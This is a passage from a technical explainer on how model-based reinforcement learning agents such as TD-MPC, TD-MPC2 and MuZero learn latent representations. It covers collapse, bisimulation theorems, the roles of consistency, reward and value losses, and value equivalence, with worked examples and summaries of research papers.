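For a special case, Tang and colleagues also describe which encoders training favours. Let T be the table of probabilities that the agent moves from each state to each other state. A column u is an eigenvector of T, with eigenvalue λ, if Tu = λu. In practical terms, if a latent number takes the values in u, its expected value one step later is λ times its present value. A property that never changes has an eigenvalue of 1, while one that is drawn afresh at every step has an eigenvalue of 0. If T is symmetric, all starting states are equally likely, and the columns start perpendicular with length 1, then training never lowers the quantity

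f = sum of the squared entries of ΦᵀTΦ.

For an encoder made of eigenvectors, f is the sum of their squared eigenvalues. Training therefore tends to fill the latent state with whatever is easiest to predict from one step to the next, whether or not it matters to any task.

Suppose a cup can stand in six places, three on each of two tables. At each step it moves to a random place on its own table with probability 0.99, or on the other table with probability 0.01. The transition matrix has eigenvalues 1, 0.98 and four zeros. The eigenvector for 1 is the same for all six places, and the one for 0.98 only distinguishes the tables. With two latent numbers, f is highest for an encoder that gives the three places on the first table the latent state (0.58, 0) and the three on the second (0, 0.58). This encoder has perpendicular columns and has not collapsed completely, but it no longer distinguishes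 places on the same table. An agent whose goal is a picture of the cup in one place could not tell that place from the other two on that table.

If the latent state is a single number, the theorem allows complete collapse. The eigenvector for eigenvalue 1 is constant for any transition table, because each row of probabilities adds up to 1. Tang and colleagues discuss an environment with two states in which the agent switches state with probability 0.9. Solving their equations for this environment shows that just over half of all starting directions lead to the encoder (0.71, 0.71), which gives both states the same latent state. The others lead to (0.71, −0.71), which separates them. (Tang and colleagues report a different end point for starts near the second encoder, but to reach it f would have to fall from about 0.64 to 0, which their theorem rules out.) In a latent state with 512 numbers,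 one constant column would do little harm.

The result about f is also weaker for environments with irreversible events. A cup that falls off a table does not return to it, so T is not symmetric, and f can decrease as well as increase. In simulations of random environments without symmetry, f still rose well above its starting value in most cases, though not always to its maximum. In a three-state example that Tang and colleagues built to be difficult, it hardly rose. The preservation of ΦᵀΦ does not depend on symmetry, so the columns stay distinct in these environments too, but it is harder to predict what they will encode.

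### Comparisons in trained agents

Hansen and colleagues trained four versions of TD-MPC to test how much the consistency loss contributes. They used 15 control tasks with numerical measurements as input and ran each task five times. All four versions kept the reward and value losses. One had no additional loss on the latent state, one reconstructed the measurements with a decoder, one used a loss adapted from EfficientZero, and one used latent consistency. Latent consistency gave the most consistent results across tasks. Reconstruction and the EfficientZero loss both did better than no additional loss, but Hansen and colleagues do not rank those two.

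They call EfficientZero's loss contrastive, but it is based on SimSiam, which Tang and colleagues classify as non-contrastive. SimSiam has no term that pushes the latent states of different observations apart, so the comparison does not show whether such a term works better or worse than latent consistency.

The experiment measured return, the total reward per episode, rather than collapse. A high return makes complete collapse very unlikely, because an agent with a constant encoder could not respond to its observations and could hardly balance a pole. But the encoder could lose distinctions that the task did not need without lowering the return. Every version also trained the encoder on reward and value, so the experiment does not show what would happen under the consistency loss alone. The ablation does show that latent consistency helped agents that already had those two losses.

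*Simplified Temporal Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a similar result for an agent whose encoder learns from consistency and reward but not from value. On tasks of medium difficulty, the agent did reasonably well with reward prediction alone and with either reconstruction or consistency added. It learned to make a simulated dog walk only with consistency added.

*Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain* (Fang and Stachenfeld, 2023) measured the cosine similarity of random pairs of latent states, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The agent searched for a hidden reward on an 8-by-8 grid, and its latent state had only ten numbers. Latent states began very similar in all versions of the agent. Training on value alone separated them least and left more of the latent numbers permanently inactive. Adding a predictive loss separated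 them more and let the agent learn the task with a smaller latent state. The experiment shows that value learning alone can leave latent states similar in a small network. It does not show that latent consistency alone would separate them, because the predictive loss included a term that pushed random pairs of latent states apart.

The most direct evidence on collapse comes from an appendix to *Simplified Temporal Consistency Reinforcement Learning*. Its tests on a simulated running cheetah, seen through a camera, suggest that reward prediction did more to prevent collapse than the target encoder, which the paper's overview credits. When the reward network trained separately, so that its gradient no longer reached the encoder, the latent states collapsed, apparently with the target encoder still in place. Training the dynamics model at five times the learning rate of the other networks, which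 brings the predictor closer to the optimum that the theory assumes, helped in some runs, but others still collapsed. When the reward gradient did reach the encoder, the agent avoided collapse even with a plain stop-gradient instead of a target encoder, though it controlled the cheetah less well.

These tests cover a single task, and the paper does not say how it identified collapse, so they are suggestive at best. They are consistent with the mathematics, in which a stop-gradient prevents collapse only under conditions that real training does not meet. Other results on models without reward prediction also suggest that latent consistency alone is not enough. LeWorldModel depends on a separate safeguard against collapse, and in a small counting task, an encoder trained only on consistency put all its latent states into one cluster.

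## Which situations reward prediction and consistency keep apart

Reward prediction penalises a constant encoder as soon as two observations have different rewards, because a reward network that receives the same latent state for both must be wrong about at least one. Reward prediction alone separates few situations. If an agent gets a reward of 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else, an encoder needs only two latent states to predict reward perfectly. Adding the latent consistency loss separates many more.

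Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, proved exactly which situations the encoder must represent differently when both losses reach their minimum. They studied a simplified version of TD-MPC2 in which only consistency and one prediction target, such as the reward, train the encoder. JEPAs (joint-embedding predictive architectures) are models that predict the encoding of an observation instead of the observation itself.

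### The theorem and its proof

The theorem assumes a deterministic environment, where the current observation o and the action a fully determine the next observation, f(o, a). The reward r(o) depends only on the observation. Suppose that training has produced a perfect model, so that for every observation and every action

R(E(o)) = r(o) and d(E(o), a) = E(f(o, a)).

Then any two observations that are not bisimilar have different latent states. The shortest proof assumes that two observations share a latent state and works out what follows:

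1. Suppose E(o₁) = E(o₂).
2. The reward network receives the same input for both observations, so it predicts the same reward. Both predictions are correct, so r(o₁) = r(o₂).
3. For any action a, the dynamics model also receives the same input twice and makes the same prediction. Both predictions are correct, so E(f(o₁, a)) = E(f(o₂, a)).
4. The two next observations therefore share a latent state as well, and steps 2 and 3 apply to them in turn. The rewards agree now and after every sequence of actions, which makes o₁ and o₂ bisimilar.

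Yu and colleagues call this the No Unhealthy Representation Collapse theorem. They prove it in the opposite direction, from the first step where the rewards differ back to the two original observations.

Step 3 shows why a loss that permits complete collapse can still help prevent merging. The dynamics model gives one output for each input. Once reward prediction has made two next states differ, the model cannot predict both from a single starting state, so the starting states must differ too. The same argument applies to the states before those.

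### A room with a switch

Yu and colleagues build the set of distinguishable pairs in rounds to find which pairs of observations the theorem keeps apart. The first round adds every pair with different rewards. Each later round adds every pair for which some action leads to a pair already in the set. The procedure ends when a round adds nothing, and the pairs outside the set are then bisimilar. With n observations, at most n − 1 rounds can add pairs, because each such round splits at least one group of observations that no earlier round had distinguished.

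In a simple example, a room has five positions in a row, numbered 0 to 4, and a switch that is either on or off. This makes ten situations, and the observation shows both the position and the state of the switch. From any position, the agent can move left, move right or toggle the switch. A move into a wall does nothing.

Suppose the agent earns 1 whenever it is at position 4, and 0 elsewhere. Round 1 separates position 4 from the other positions. Round 2 separates position 3 from positions 0 to 2, because a move to the right leads to the reward only from position 3. Round 3 separates position 2, round 4 separates position 1 from position 0, and round 5 adds nothing. The switch changes neither the reward nor the position each action leads to, so the encoder may ignore it and needs five latent states, one for each position. The encoder must keep 40 pairs of situations apart. Different rewards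 separate only 16 of them directly, and the other 24 require consistency.

Now suppose the agent earns 1 at position 4 only if the switch is on. The rounds then separate all ten situations:

| Round | Situations that now stand alone | Groups in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Position 4 with the switch on | 2 |
| 2 | Position 4 off, position 3 on | 4 |
| 3 | Position 3 off, position 2 on | 6 |
| 4 | Position 2 off, position 1 on | 8 |
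| 5 | Position 1 off, position 0 on, position 0 off | 10 |

The switch matters even at position 0, four moves from the reward. If the agent moves right four times without touching the switch, it earns the reward only if the switch was on. An encoder that ignored the switch at position 0 would therefore make a wrong prediction somewhere along that path.

If the reward is the same everywhere, round 1 finds no pairs and the procedure stops. One latent state is then enough, so the theorem does not rule out complete collapse.

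These are minimum numbers of latent states. When the reward depends only on position, an encoder that gives all ten situations different latent states also allows perfect predictions, because the dynamics model can learn what toggling does. The theorem rules out certain merges but does not require any, so irrelevant detail can survive. *Before We Adapt* (2026) ran experiments on the original TD-MPC, testing, among other things, whether a linear classifier could tell from the latent state which room the agent was in. It concludes that learning in latent space does not automatically remove such context, and that what remains depends on the type of observation and the setting in which the agent is evaluated.

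### Counting objects

Yu and colleagues tested the theorem on 64-by-64-pixel images containing zero to eight objects. All objects in an episode share one randomly chosen shape and colour. Each action adds or removes one object, and every object then moves to a new random position. The reward is 1 for images with four objects and 0 otherwise. The agent acted at random for 300,000 steps, so it never had to learn how to obtain the reward.

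The theorem predicts at least nine different latent states, one for each number of objects, even though there are only two reward values. For example, images with three and five objects both have a reward of 0, but adding one object leads to the reward only from three. By the same reasoning, images with zero objects and one object have different latent states, because four additions lead to the reward only from zero.

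The researchers plotted the latent states of 256 random images. They also trained a decoder alongside the model to see what visual detail the latent states contained, and blocked its gradient so that it could not influence the encoder. They compared four ways to train the encoder:

| What trained the encoder | Latent states |
|---|---|
| Reward and consistency | Nine clusters, one for each number of objects |
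| Reward alone | Three coarse groups: 0–2, 3–5 and 6–8 objects |
| Consistency alone | One cluster |
| A random target and consistency | Separated, but not by number of objects |

When the encoder was trained with reward and consistency together, the decoder could not recover the objects' shape, colour or position. In the last version, the researchers replaced the reward with 256 numbers computed from the pixels by a fixed random linear formula, so almost any two images had different targets. The decoder could then recover positions and some information about shape and colour from the latent states. The choice of target had a large effect on what the encoder kept, as expected from the theorem.

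The nine clusters are good evidence that consistency and a two-valued reward together can keep apart situations that the reward alone does not distinguish, but weaker evidence that training reliably discards everything else. Compact clusters sometimes spread into large blobs during training, and Yu and colleagues made all their plots when the clusters were most compact. They also chose a 69-layer encoder because they expected one that deep to merge bisimilar images. A shallower encoder might have kept the shape and colour, which are easy to predict because they stay fixed within an episode.

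The comparison with single losses is less tightly controlled than it appears in the table. Training on reward alone did not converge at the original learning rate, so the researchers lowered the rate for that version. They cite earlier work for the single cluster under consistency alone and do not plot it. Their model also had no stop-gradient, which makes collapse under consistency alone more likely than in TD-MPC2.

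The random object positions also mean that the test environment is not strictly deterministic, because the same image and action can lead to many different next images. When the target is the reward, the consistency loss can still reach zero if the encoder gives all possible arrangements the same latent state, because the dynamics model then has only one state to predict. This helps to explain why the decoder could not recover the positions. But the random target changes with the positions, so predicting it perfectly would require a latent state that includes them. The dynamics model would then have to predict random positions. The two losses therefore cannot both be zero, and the theorem does not strictly cover that version of the experiment.

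### Why the theorem can apply to TD-MPC2

The theorem still applies to TD-MPC2 despite its stop-gradient. The proof requires only perfect predictions, and a stop-gradient affects how training reaches them without changing the size of the prediction error. For the original TD-MPC, the target encoder must also match the current encoder.

The proof needs two small adjustments. Hansen and colleagues predict the reward from the latent state and the action together, so step 2 has to compare the rewards of two observations separately for each action. In the switch room, this gives the same classes if the agent earns the reward for an action that leaves it at position 4. TD-MPC2's cross-entropy can also stay above zero for a perfect prediction, so "zero loss" has to mean that the predicted probabilities match the target exactly. Two different rewards within the range of the bins have different target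 probabilities, so the same latent state and action still cannot give a perfect prediction for both.

TD-MPC2 makes most of its predictions from predicted latent states, whereas the theorem is about encodings of real observations. At zero consistency loss the two are identical, so the proof still works. Before that point, the length of the training segments matters. A segment of three steps includes three rewards, so the reward loss can directly penalise the merging of two situations only if their rewards differ within three actions. At position 0 in the switch room, it takes four moves to find out whether the switch was on. Of the two losses in the theorem, only consistency penalises merging those two situations, by way of the states one step later. (Value prediction, which also trains TD-MPC2's encoder, covers a longer period.)

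### When the premises fail

Real environments are often random, or appear so to the agent. For the dropped cup that lands upright (1) or tipped over (−1) with equal probability, the best prediction was 0. Suppose a cup dropped at another spot always ends up leaning against a wall, which the encoder represents as 0. The best prediction is again 0, so the encoder can give both starting situations the same latent state without raising the consistency loss, even though they lead to different outcomes. Reward predictions later in the segment may still penalise the merge, but the theorem no longer guarantees this.

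A deterministic environment can also look random if the observation omits part of the state. TD-MPC's stack of three frames captures motion, but it doesn't show an object that was hidden in all three.

The theorem also assumes perfect predictions for every observation and action. Yu and colleagues prove another version for a limited set of recordings, which guarantees separation only for pairs of observations that the recordings show to be different. Both observations must appear as the start of a recorded step. If the two observations have equal rewards, the recordings must include the same action taken from both, and that action must lead to a pair already known to differ.

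Suppose the recordings from the switch room include every move to the left and right but no use of the switch, and the agent earns 1 at position 4 only with the switch on. The five situations with the switch on remain distinguishable because they are at different distances from the reward. With the switch off, no recorded action leads to a reward, so nothing in the recordings separates those five. The recordings then require six latent states instead of ten. More data can add pairs of situations that must stay apart, but cannot remove any.

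This version of the theorem guarantees little for robots whose actions are continuous. If a motor accepts any torque between −1 and 1, an agent will seldom apply exactly the same torque in two situations, so strictly the recordings show few differences beyond those in immediate reward. An agent can still learn more distinctions, because a neural network usually makes similar predictions for similar actions. This depends on how the network generalises, which the theorem does not cover.

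### How far apart the latent states have to be

Even if all premises hold, "different" can mean very close together. How close depends on how sharply the networks respond to small changes in their input. Suppose that moving the latent state by a distance D changes the predicted reward by at most K·D, and that one step of the dynamics model multiplies the distance between two latent states by at most L. If the rewards of two situations differ by Δ after k actions, then perfect predictions require

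D ≥ Δ / (K · Lᵏ).

In the switch room, the two situations at position 0 lead to rewards that differ by 1 after four moves. With K = 10 and L = 2, their latent states could be as little as 1/160, or about 0.006, apart. This is tiny compared with the length of TD-MPC2's latent states, which is at least 2.83. A planner that predicts rewards can still use the difference, because the dynamics model doubles the distance at every move, but it would barely affect a planner that measures distance to a latent goal.

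Because these distances are so small, losing a distinction also adds little to the loss when the losses are not exactly zero. With the same K and L, the two situations at position 1 could have latent states 0.0125 apart. If the encoder then merges the two situations at position 0, the best prediction after a move to the right is the midpoint between those two latent states. Each prediction is off by 0.00625, a squared error of about 0.00004. That is too small for someone looking at a training curve to notice that the agent can no longer see the switch from position 0.

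An earlier paper provides guarantees that allow for such errors. Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, studied models trained to predict rewards and next latent states. They assume that the model's own value estimate for a policy changes by at most K_V times the distance between two latent states. For any such policy, the true values Q of an action in two situations s₁ and s₂ then satisfy

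|Q(s₁, a) − Q(s₂, a)| ≤ K_V ‖E(s₁) − E(s₂)‖ + 2(ε_R + γ K_V ε_d) / (1 − γ).

Here ε_R is the largest reward error and ε_d the largest error in predicting the next latent state, over all situations and actions. The last term limits how much the values of two situations with the same latent state can differ. If both errors are zero, the values must be equal.

That limit can be loose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, K_V = 10, and both predictions have errors of at most 0.01, then values can range from 0 to 100 and the last term is 21.8. A model with these fairly small errors could therefore merge two situations whose values differ by more than a fifth of the range. The actual damage may be much smaller, because the formula allows for the worst case at every future step.

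Nobody can measure the largest error over all situations in a large environment, so Gelada and colleagues also prove a bound based on average errors. This bound divides the average error by how often the policy visits each of the two situations. For a situation that makes up a thousandth of the agent's experience, this multiplies the error by 1,000. The guarantee is therefore weakest for rare situations, such as when a cup is about to fall.

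The 2019 theory also covers random environments. There it compares the whole distribution of predicted latent states with the distribution of actual ones, rather than a single prediction with the average outcome, so it does penalise the example with the cup and the wall. This comparison takes a lot of computation, and Gelada and colleagues assumed deterministic transitions in their own experiments. To cover the best possible policy, the theory also requires that the latent dynamics increase distances by less than a factor of 1/γ per step, which is about 1% for γ = 0.99. They call this a relatively strong assumption and added a penalty on steep networks during training to help satisfy it. TD-MPC2's objective has no such term.

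### Whether training gets there

All these results describe a model after successful training. Gelada and colleagues also examined the training process, in a simulated world where an agent earns reward for running clockwise around a ring-shaped track. Early in training, the latent states shrank almost to zero, which made the next latent state easy to predict but left the reward error high. After a few thousand training steps, the encoder moved out of this near-collapsed state. Transition error rose slightly, reward error fell much further, and the two numbers in the latent state came to reflect the agent's position on the track.

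A second version of this world had four identical tracks. The agent started on a random track and could not leave it. The encoder gave matching positions on different tracks almost the same latent state. This merge is harmless because matching positions are bisimilar.

When Gelada and colleagues trained an encoder on Atari games only to predict rewards and next latent states, the latent states collapsed to zero. They trained a value network on these states but did not let its gradient reach the encoder. Larger training batches, which contain a greater variety of rewards, did not solve the problem. The agent played as well as one with a random, untrained encoder only after they added a reconstruction loss. They concluded that the transition loss seemed to dominate. An additional loss, which trained the model to predict a latent state of zero at the end of a game, may also have contributed.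 TD-MPC2 trains its encoder to predict value as well as reward, so it need not fail in the same way. Still, the experiment shows that including a reward loss does not ensure that training finds an encoder with low reward error.

Another of their Atari experiments seems at first to contradict the theorem. They added the reward and transition losses to C51, an agent that learns to predict the distribution of its future rewards, and then removed each loss in turn. The transition loss alone worked as well as both together, but with the reward loss alone, performance crashed on the game Seaquest. If reward prediction prevents collapse, one might expect the reward loss alone to work and the transition loss alone to fail.

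The likely explanation is that the transition loss was never the only training signal. C51's own loss also trained the encoder, and it would have risen if the encoder had merged situations with very different prospects. Adding reward prediction to such an agent may therefore provide little new information. This does not explain why reward prediction hurt performance on Seaquest, and Gelada and colleagues offer no explanation. The experiment measured game scores, not which situations shared a latent state, so its results are compatible with the theorem but do not test it.

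### What a trained TD-MPC2 keeps about a pendulum

In *Recovered or Memorized?*, Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied more directly what TD-MPC2's latent states contain. They trained 35 models to swing up a simulated pendulum, five in each of seven settings. The settings varied the length of the training segments, the size of the latent state and the amount of noise added to the data. Instead of the pendulum's three usual measurements, the agent received 32 numbers that a fixed random network computed from them.

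To compare latent states with the real pendulum, the researchers fitted a linear map, plus a constant, from each model's latent states to the 32 observed numbers. They had each model predict 5, 10 or 25 steps ahead, used the map to translate the predicted latent states, and compared the resulting path with the true one. A score of 1 means the two paths match, and 0 means the prediction is as bad as assuming the pendulum does not move.

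They also scored some simple alternatives, including a "memorizer" that finds the most similar situation in part of the recorded data and replays what followed. If TD-MPC2 had only stored its training data, it should do no better than the memorizer. The table shows average results for the standard setting, except for the fourth column, which covers all seven settings.

| Steps ahead | TD-MPC2's score | Best simple alternative | Settings in which TD-MPC2 was significantly better | Error after an intervention |
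|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.465 | 2 of 7 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.577 | 0.277 | 6 of 7 | 1.61 |
| 25 | −0.013 | 0 | 0 of 7 | 2.09 |

At ten steps, TD-MPC2 did clearly better than the memorizer in every setting except the one without added noise, where results varied widely between models. This is hard to reconcile with complete collapse. With a constant encoder, every prediction would translate to the same point, which could hardly follow pendulums that start in many different positions. At 25 steps, the memorizer and the other trained or untrained alternatives all scored below 0, so TD-MPC2 was compared only with predicting that the pendulum does not move, and it did not do significantly better.

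The last column comes from a stricter test. Francisco and colleagues changed part of the latent state, let the model predict what would follow, and compared the effect with that of the corresponding change in the simulator. An error of 0 is a perfect match, and a model in which the change had no effect would have an error of about 1. At five steps, the average error was between 0.84 and 1.05, depending on the setting. At 10 and 25 steps it was above 1 in all seven settings, so the models predicted the effect less accurately than if they had predicted no effect.

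This does not contradict the theorem, even though some later reward should distinguish almost any two pendulum states. The theorem requires different latent states for such pairs, but a linear map need not be able to translate them into measurements. The theorem also assumes perfect dynamics, which these models clearly lacked at 25 steps. The interventions used states with unusually high speeds, outside the range of the training data, so the errors may reflect poor predictions in unfamiliar situations more than lost distinctions in familiar ones.

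Francisco and colleagues acknowledge that the latent states might contain the pendulum's dynamics in a nonlinear form, or outside the part they changed. Their path score also tolerates timing errors, so a model can score well if it predicts the right path at the wrong speed. They suggest that the lack of a decoder may have caused the poor responses to interventions, but they trained no model with a decoder for comparison. They also did not vary the reward or consistency losses, so their results cannot show which loss kept the information the models had, or which failed to keep the rest.

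## What value prediction adds

A value prediction covers all the reward the agent will receive from a given point on, while a reward prediction covers only one step. That total depends on the agent's actions, so a value is always defined for a particular policy π, the rule the agent uses to choose actions. The state value V^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards if the agent starts in state s and follows π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the same sum if the agent first takes action a and then follows π. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, distinguishes prediction, which means estimating these values for a fixed policy, from control, which means finding the best policy. The best policy's values are called the optimal values, V* and Q*.

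TD-MPC and TD-MPC2 learn Q for their current policy. Each target is one observed reward plus the target network's discounted estimate of the next state's value. Suppose γ is 0.9, an action earns no reward, and the target network estimates the next state's value at 5. The target is then 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If the next state's true value is 8, the target should be 7.2, and it stays too low until the estimate improves.

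### What value alone merges

Value adds up rewards that arrive at different times, so different futures can have the same total. With γ = 0.9, suppose state u pays 0 now and leads to a state with value 1, while state w pays 0.9 now and leads to a state with value 0. Then

V(u) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and V(w) = 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.9.

If all actions have the same effect in states u and w, their action values are also 0.9. An encoder trained only on value can map both states to the same latent state and still allow perfect value predictions. Reward prediction rules this out because the two rewards differ by 0.9, so a reward network that receives the same latent state for both must be off by at least 0.45 on one of them.

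Where actions do differ, action values distinguish more situations than state values do. In the room with five positions and a switch, suppose again that the agent earns 1 at position 4 only with the switch on. Staying there forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and each action needed to get there multiplies the value by 0.9. Position 4 with the switch off and position 3 with the switch on are both one action away, so both have an optimal state value of 9. But the agent must toggle the switch at position 4 and move right at position 3. Toggling has an action value of 9 at position 4 and only 7.29 at position 3, where it turns the switch off. Optimal state values sort the ten situations into six groups, while optimal action values distinguish all ten.

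### How consistency recovers the reward

With value prediction, latent consistency separates u and w without any reward prediction. The successors of u and w have values 1 and 0, so value prediction requires the successors to have different latent states. A dynamics model cannot predict both successors from the same latent state, so u and w must have different latent states too.

Ni and colleagues prove a general version, in which the encoder determines the expected reward whenever it supports both optimal value prediction and next-latent prediction. The argument rearranges the definition of the optimal action value:

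1. The optimal action value is the expected reward plus the discounted value of the best next action: Q*(s, a) = E[r] + γ E[max Q*(s′, a′)].
2. The value network computes Q*(s, a) from the latent state z and the action a.
3. From the same z and a, the dynamics model gives the probabilities of the next latent state z′, and the value network gives the best value available from each z′.
4. Subtracting leaves the reward: E[r] = Q(z, a) − γ E[max Q(z′, a′)].

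The right side of the last equation depends only on z and a, so two situations with the same latent state must have the same expected reward for every action. The subtraction gives 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 for u and 0.9 − 0.9 × 0 = 0.9 for w.

The theorem requires the value network to be exactly right for every situation and action, including actions the agent never takes. The latent state must also determine the whole probability distribution of the next latent state, whereas a squared consistency loss fits only its average. The average is enough in a deterministic environment, but not for the randomly dropped cup, whose average latent state after the drop can match that of a cup leaning against a wall. If an upright cup has a value of 10, a tipped one 0 and a leaning one 2, the true expected value after the drop is 5. A calculation based on the average latent state uses 2 instead and gets the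 reward wrong by 0.9 × 3 = 2.7.

Ni and colleagues' theorem uses optimal values, while TD-MPC learns the values of its current policy. The same subtraction works if the policy's next action replaces the best one, because TD-MPC's policy chooses that action from the latent state alone.

Ni and colleagues also allow for errors. If the dynamics are exact but each value may be off by up to α, the recovered reward may be off by up to (1 + γ)α. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, values range up to 100. A value error of 0.5, half a percent of that range, could put the recovered reward off by 0.995, nearly the whole range of the reward. The calculation takes a small difference between two large numbers, so a network with good value estimates can still contain almost no usable information about the next reward. This is a practical reason to train reward prediction directly, even though it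 is redundant according to the theorem.

### No further distinctions at zero loss

Two bisimilar states have the same optimal value, because every sequence of actions earns the same rewards from both. An encoder that merges only bisimilar states therefore allows perfect prediction of value, as well as of reward and the next latent state. Once the reward and consistency losses have reached their minimum, value prediction cannot rule out any further merges.

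A suboptimal policy can have different values in two bisimilar states if it acts differently in them. In TD-MPC, this cannot happen once the encoder maps both to the same latent state, because the policy then receives the same input for both.

If reward with consistency and value with consistency require the same distinctions, a designer could drop either prediction. Ni and colleagues dropped reward prediction from ALM(3), an agent that predicts rewards and plans three steps ahead, by replacing its encoder training with value learning and a one-step consistency loss. On simulated robots, over 500,000 steps and 12 runs each, the simpler agent learned about as fast as ALM(3) with a four-legged robot and faster with a cheetah and a two-legged walker. It did worse with a humanoid, which they attribute to the way ALM(3) improves its policy. Because they changed several parts at once, the comparison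 does not isolate the effect of dropping reward prediction, but the results are consistent with the theorem.

### Rewards beyond the training segment

Value prediction can still make an important difference before the losses reach zero. TD-MPC2's three-step segments are too short for the reward loss to directly penalise an encoder that ignores the switch at position 0. TD-MPC's five-step segments are long enough in this room, but not in one with ten positions. A value target has no such limit, because it includes an estimate of all later rewards.

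Value prediction can also penalize merging situations much more than the consistency loss does. In the earlier example with steep networks, merging the two situations at position 0 added a squared consistency error of only about 0.00004. The optimal value of moving right from position 0 is 6.56 with the switch on and 5.90 with it off. If the encoder merges the two, the best single prediction is halfway between these values and is off by 0.33 each time, a squared error of about 0.11. With TD-MPC's loss weights, the value term is then more than 100 times larger than the consistency term.

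Value differences shrink only by the discount factor with each step away from the reward, while the encoder and dynamics model can shrink latent differences much faster. On a logarithmic scale like that of TD-MPC2's bins, however, a difference of 0.66 between two large values is smaller than the same difference near zero.

The value gap also reflects how much a distinction matters for the reward. In the switch room the gap is modest because one action corrects the mistake. If the switch were stuck, the value at position 0 would be 6.56 with the switch on and 0 with it off, and merging the two states would produce 100 times as much squared error as when the switch works. Likewise, if a task requires a cup to stand and the agent cannot pick it up after it falls, value prediction should penalise merging the upright and fallen states especially strongly.

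### Targets that move and start out wrong

All this assumes accurate value targets, which the agent does not have at first. TD-MPC's value network initially predicts 0 for everything, so its first targets contain only the immediate reward. Suppose the agent repeatedly replaces every value in the switch room with its target, always assuming the best next action. After the first round, only position 4 with the switch on has a value above 0. After the second, the two situations one action away have a value of 0.9. Position 0 with the switch on reaches 0.66 in the fifth round, while position 0 with the switch off is still at 0. In the first four rounds both have a target of 0, so the value loss does not distinguish them. In actual training, each round takes many updates because the target network follows the current one slowly. Until the agent has found a reward, there is no value to pass back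 to earlier situations.

The encoder can also remove a distinction from its own targets. When the agent moves right from position 0, the reward is zero in both situations, so the two targets differ only if the value network can distinguish the situations at position 1. If the encoder has merged those two situations, the targets for position 0 are also equal, however long training continues. The consistency loss has the same weakness. With either loss, the encoder has to learn a distinction close to the reward before it can learn it at positions farther away.

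MuZero shortens this chain by adding up several observed rewards before adding its own value estimate. A merge one step ahead matters less because the target already includes observed rewards from later steps. The drawback is that those rewards came from past actions that the current policy might no longer choose.

Value targets also change when the policy changes. Suppose an agent in the switch room has never used the switch. Under its policy, all five situations with the switch off have a value of 0. Once the agent learns to toggle the switch, their values rise to between 5.90 and 9, and the encoder has to separate situations that previously had the same target. The encoder may also learn unnecessary distinctions if early errors give two bisimilar states different targets.

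### Models that need only get value right

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ask how little a model has to get right to be useful for planning. Their answer uses the Bellman update, which looks one step ahead. It takes any function v that assigns a number to each state, and computes for a policy π

T_π v(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)].

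Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they produce the same update for every policy and function in those sets. The models may differ in every other way.

A model might describe w correctly but treat u as if it were w, predicting a reward of 0.9 and a next state of value 0. If v is the true value function, the update for u is 0.9 both in this model and in reality, so the model passes. If v is 0 everywhere, the update is just the reward, which is 0.9 in the model but 0 in reality, so the model fails. Adding functions or policies to the test can only reduce the set of models that pass, and if the test includes all functions and all policies, only a perfect model passes.

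Grimm and colleagues also calculate that, when the rewards are known, the transition models that still pass have at most n(nA − mk) free dimensions, for n states, A actions, m independent policies and k independent functions. The switch room has ten states and three actions, so a transition model starts with 270 free probabilities. With three policies and five functions, the limit is 150. With three policies and ten functions, it is 0, so only the true transitions pass.

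Leaving some of those dimensions free helps when a model is too small to represent everything. In tests on simple navigation, catching and pole-balancing tasks, value-equivalent models led to better policies than models trained to predict transitions as accurately as possible. The advantage was largest when the models had the least capacity. These experiments used models of known states, and Grimm and colleagues left open whether value equivalence could also train an encoder.

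*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) tightens this condition by requiring a model to give the correct long-run value of each policy in the set, and loosens it by dropping the requirement for other functions. The model that treats u as w would pass, since its long-run values are correct even though its reward for u is wrong. If the set contains every deterministic policy, the best policy in the model is also the best in the environment, even if the model gets many irrelevant details wrong.

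The guarantee fails if even one policy is missing from the set, because that policy may be the only optimal one. In the switch room, suppose a model has the correct value for every policy that only moves left and right, but predicts that toggling does nothing. At position 4 with the switch off, this model gives every plan a value of 0. The true value of toggling is 9, but a planner that uses the model has no basis for preferring it. So a model can have the correct value for every policy the agent has followed so far and still be useless for finding a better one.

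### What MuZero's model learns

MuZero is the best-known agent of this kind. It has no consistency loss. Grimm and colleagues argue that, under mild assumptions, minimising MuZero's loss also reduces the error in long-run values. Ni and colleagues classify agents by what their encoders must represent. They list MuZero as "unknown" and place TD-MPC among the agents that predict their own next latent state.

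Predicting reward and value only at the current step can still fail to separate states that the consistency loss does not separate. If a waiting step is added before u and another before w, both waiting states have reward 0 and value 0.81, so neither the reward loss nor the value loss separates them, although their rewards differ one step later. MuZero separates them by predicting rewards along a whole segment, but it need not separate states of equal value whose rewards differ only after the segment ends. Merging such states does not harm an agent whose only objective is the reward, because their values are equal.

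*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how accurate such a model is. The researchers trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. None of the environments had any randomness. They gave each model sequences of actions, added up the discounted rewards it predicted, and compared the total with the true one.

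The model's error for the agent's own policy was close to zero over short sequences but grew with length, even within the five or ten steps used in training. The researchers also tested every possible eight-action sequence in the pole task and every possible four-action sequence in the other two tasks. The error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. Models from early in training were also inaccurate for the agent's later, better policies in the pole and landing tasks. This inaccuracy was less visible in Breakout, perhaps because the test covered only five steps.

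To test whether the errors affect planning, He and colleagues ran MuZero's search with and without its policy network, which normally directs the search towards promising actions. Without the policy network, search using the learned model failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout. It had some success in the pole task, but did far worse than the same search using the true rules. With the policy network, search did better than the policy network alone in the pole and landing tasks, but not in Breakout. He and colleagues conclude that the policy network also keeps the search close to actions for which the model is accurate.

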